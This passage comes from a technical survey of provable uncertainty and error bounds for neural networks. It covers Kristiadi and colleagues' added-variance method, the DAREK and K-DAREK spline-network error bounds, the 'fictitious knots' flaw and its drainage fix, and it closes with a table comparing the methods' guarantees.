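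The added variance depends on distance from the origin, though, and the training data affect it only through centring and scaling, so a gap between two clusters near the origin gets almost none. Kristiadi and colleagues therefore also apply the same process to the network's hidden features, to handle inputs at ordinary distances. When they tuned the strength of this process on noise images, the false positive rate at a 95% true positive rate fell from 24.8% to 3.6% for MNIST and from 29.8% to 24.2% for CIFAR-10. Without the noise images, the CIFAR-10 rate was 29.6%, so nearly all of the CIFAR-10 improvement came from the extra data.

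### Bounding the error itself

All the bounds so far concern the model's confidence. Bounding how far a regression prediction can be from the truth requires an assumption about the true function. Ataei, Khojasteh and Dhiman (2025), in *Distance-Aware Error for Spline Networks*, assume that it can't bend too sharply. Their method, DAREK, applies to Kolmogorov–Arnold networks, in which each connection passes one number through a learned curve and each unit adds up the results. The curves are splines, made of polynomial pieces joined at points called knots, which DAREK takes from the training inputs.

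For a single curve with pieces of degree k that passes through the true values at the knots, the error at x is at most

L/(k+1)! · |x − τ₁| · |x − τ₂| ⋯ |x − τ_{k+1}|,

where τ₁ to τ_{k+1} are knots near x and L is the largest possible size of the true function's (k+1)th derivative. With straight pieces, knots at 0 and 1, and L = 2, the bound is x(1 − x). It is zero at the knots and 0.25 halfway between them. The function x² reaches it exactly, so no smaller bound would be valid.

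In a network with several layers, an error in one layer can grow by a factor of up to the next layer's Lipschitz constant. The full bound adds up these amplified errors, so it requires a Lipschitz constant for every layer of the true function, which has no unique division into layers. Ataei and colleagues tested five rules for dividing an overall constant among the layers. They prefer to divide it equally because this is simple, although two other rules led to fewer violations of the bound.

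*Worst-Case Distance-Aware Error Bounds for Neural Networks* (Ataei, Dhiman and Khojasteh, 2025) describes K-DAREK, a follow-up to DAREK that reduces this guesswork. K-DAREK uses spline curves only in the outer part of the network. The inner part is made of ordinary ReLU networks, one for each input coordinate, with spectral normalisation to control their Lipschitz constants. Ataei et al. report that the true error exceeded DAREK's bound in up to 8.2% of cases and that K-DAREK eliminated these violations. In a simulated control task with several agents, K-DAREK also reduced the average collision rate from 1.8% to 1.1%.

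Both methods still assume a known limit on the true function. A finite dataset can show that this limit is too low but not that it is high enough, since the function could spike sharply between two training points.

### Zero error where there are no data

*Draining Fictitious Knots* (Ataei, Khojasteh and Dhiman, September 2026) reports a flaw in DAREK that appears when there is more than one input coordinate. The first layer computes a bound for each coordinate separately and adds the bounds together. The sum is zero wherever every coordinate matches some knot, even if the matches come from different training points.

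In their example, the two knots are the training points (−1, 0) and (1, 2). Pairing each first coordinate with each second coordinate gives four grid points. Two of these, (−1, 2) and (1, 0), are "fictitious knots" with no data. With straight pieces and L = 2 for each coordinate, the bound is |x₁ + 1|·|x₁ − 1| + |x₂|·|x₂ − 2|.

| Input | Distance to nearest training point | Bound |
|---|---|---|
| (−1, 0), a training point | 0 | 0 |
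| (−1, 1) | 1 | 1 |
| (0, 1) | 1.41 | 2 |
| (−1, 2), a fictitious knot | 2 | 0 |

Moving the input from (0, 1) to (−1, 2) takes it farther from the data, but the bound falls from 2 to 0. The problem grows quickly with dimension because m knots in n dimensions produce mⁿ grid points, only m of which are real.

Ataei and colleagues describe this as a loss of distance awareness, but the bound can also be wrong. Suppose the true function is x₁ − x₂ + 1, which is zero at both training points and has no curvature. A network that predicts zero everywhere fits the data perfectly, but at (−1, 2) its error is 2 and its bound is 0. DAREK's theorem excludes this case by assuming that each coordinate's contribution is known at the knots, whereas the training data contain only the sum of the contributions.

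The correction, called drainage, leaves the network unchanged. Outside a small box around each real knot, it uses the higher of the original bound and a ramp that rises with distance to the nearest real knot. Ataei and colleagues prove that a steep enough ramp makes uncertainty rise along every straight line from a real knot to any input closer to it than to the other real knots. The required slope can be extreme. In the example, with a box extending 0.05 on each side, the corrected value at (−1, 2) would have to be at least 80, although the original bound never exceeds 2 in the square between the training points.

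Much gentler ramps worked in the paper's tests, which measured the share of test points where uncertainty rises in the direction away from the nearest knot. Drainage raised this share from 84–87% to more than 99% in a two-dimensional problem, and from about 96% to 98–100% in a task with 100 input dimensions (locating faces in photographs). The paper summarises both results as a rise from about 85% to 98–99%, but the 85% figure comes only from the two-dimensional problem.

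These scores measure whether uncertainty rises in the right direction but don't test its size. Ataei and colleagues acknowledge that the ramp isn't itself an error bound, but argue that the corrected estimate stays valid because it is never below DAREK's. That argument fails wherever DAREK's bound is too low. With the ramp setting from their two-dimensional test, the corrected value at (−1, 2) in the example would be 0.03, still far below the possible error of 2.

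### The guarantees side by side

The table compares these results with the two ray guarantees. "Features diverge" is the condition Vx ≠ 0.

| Method | What is bounded | Where | Main assumptions | Extra data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep kernel learning | Variance tends to its prior value | Limit along almost every ray | Features diverge; kernel decays; finitely many inducing points | None |
| Posterior networks | Evidence tends to zero | Limit along almost every ray | Features diverge; density has a bounded gradient | None |
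| Two densities (Meinke and Hein) | Confidence | Beyond a calculable distance, and in a ball around a given input | Gaussian mixtures over inputs; wider Gaussians for OOD inputs in the distance theorem | OOD images |
| Interval bounds (Bitterwolf and colleagues) | Confidence | Small changes to each pixel of a given image | Network shallow enough for tight limits | OOD images |
| Certified discriminator (Meinke and colleagues) | Confidence | Small changes to each pixel of a given image, and limit along a ray | Negative output weights and diverging features for the ray limit | OOD images |
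| Gaussian last layer (Kristiadi and colleagues) | Two-class confidence stays below 100% | Limit along a ray | Gaussian weights; approximate class probabilities | Noise images, to tune the prior |
| Added cubic variance (Kristiadi and colleagues) | Confidence tends to the uniform level | Limit along every ray | Independent Gaussian process added to each class score | Noise images, optional |
| DAREK (Ataei and colleagues) | Prediction error | Every input | Known limits on the true function and its layers; known contribution of each coordinate at the knots | None |
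| K-DAREK (Ataei and colleagues) | Prediction error | Every input | Known Lipschitz limits | None |
| Drainage (Ataei and colleagues) | Direction in which uncertainty rises | Every input | Steep enough ramp; proof covers the first layer | None |
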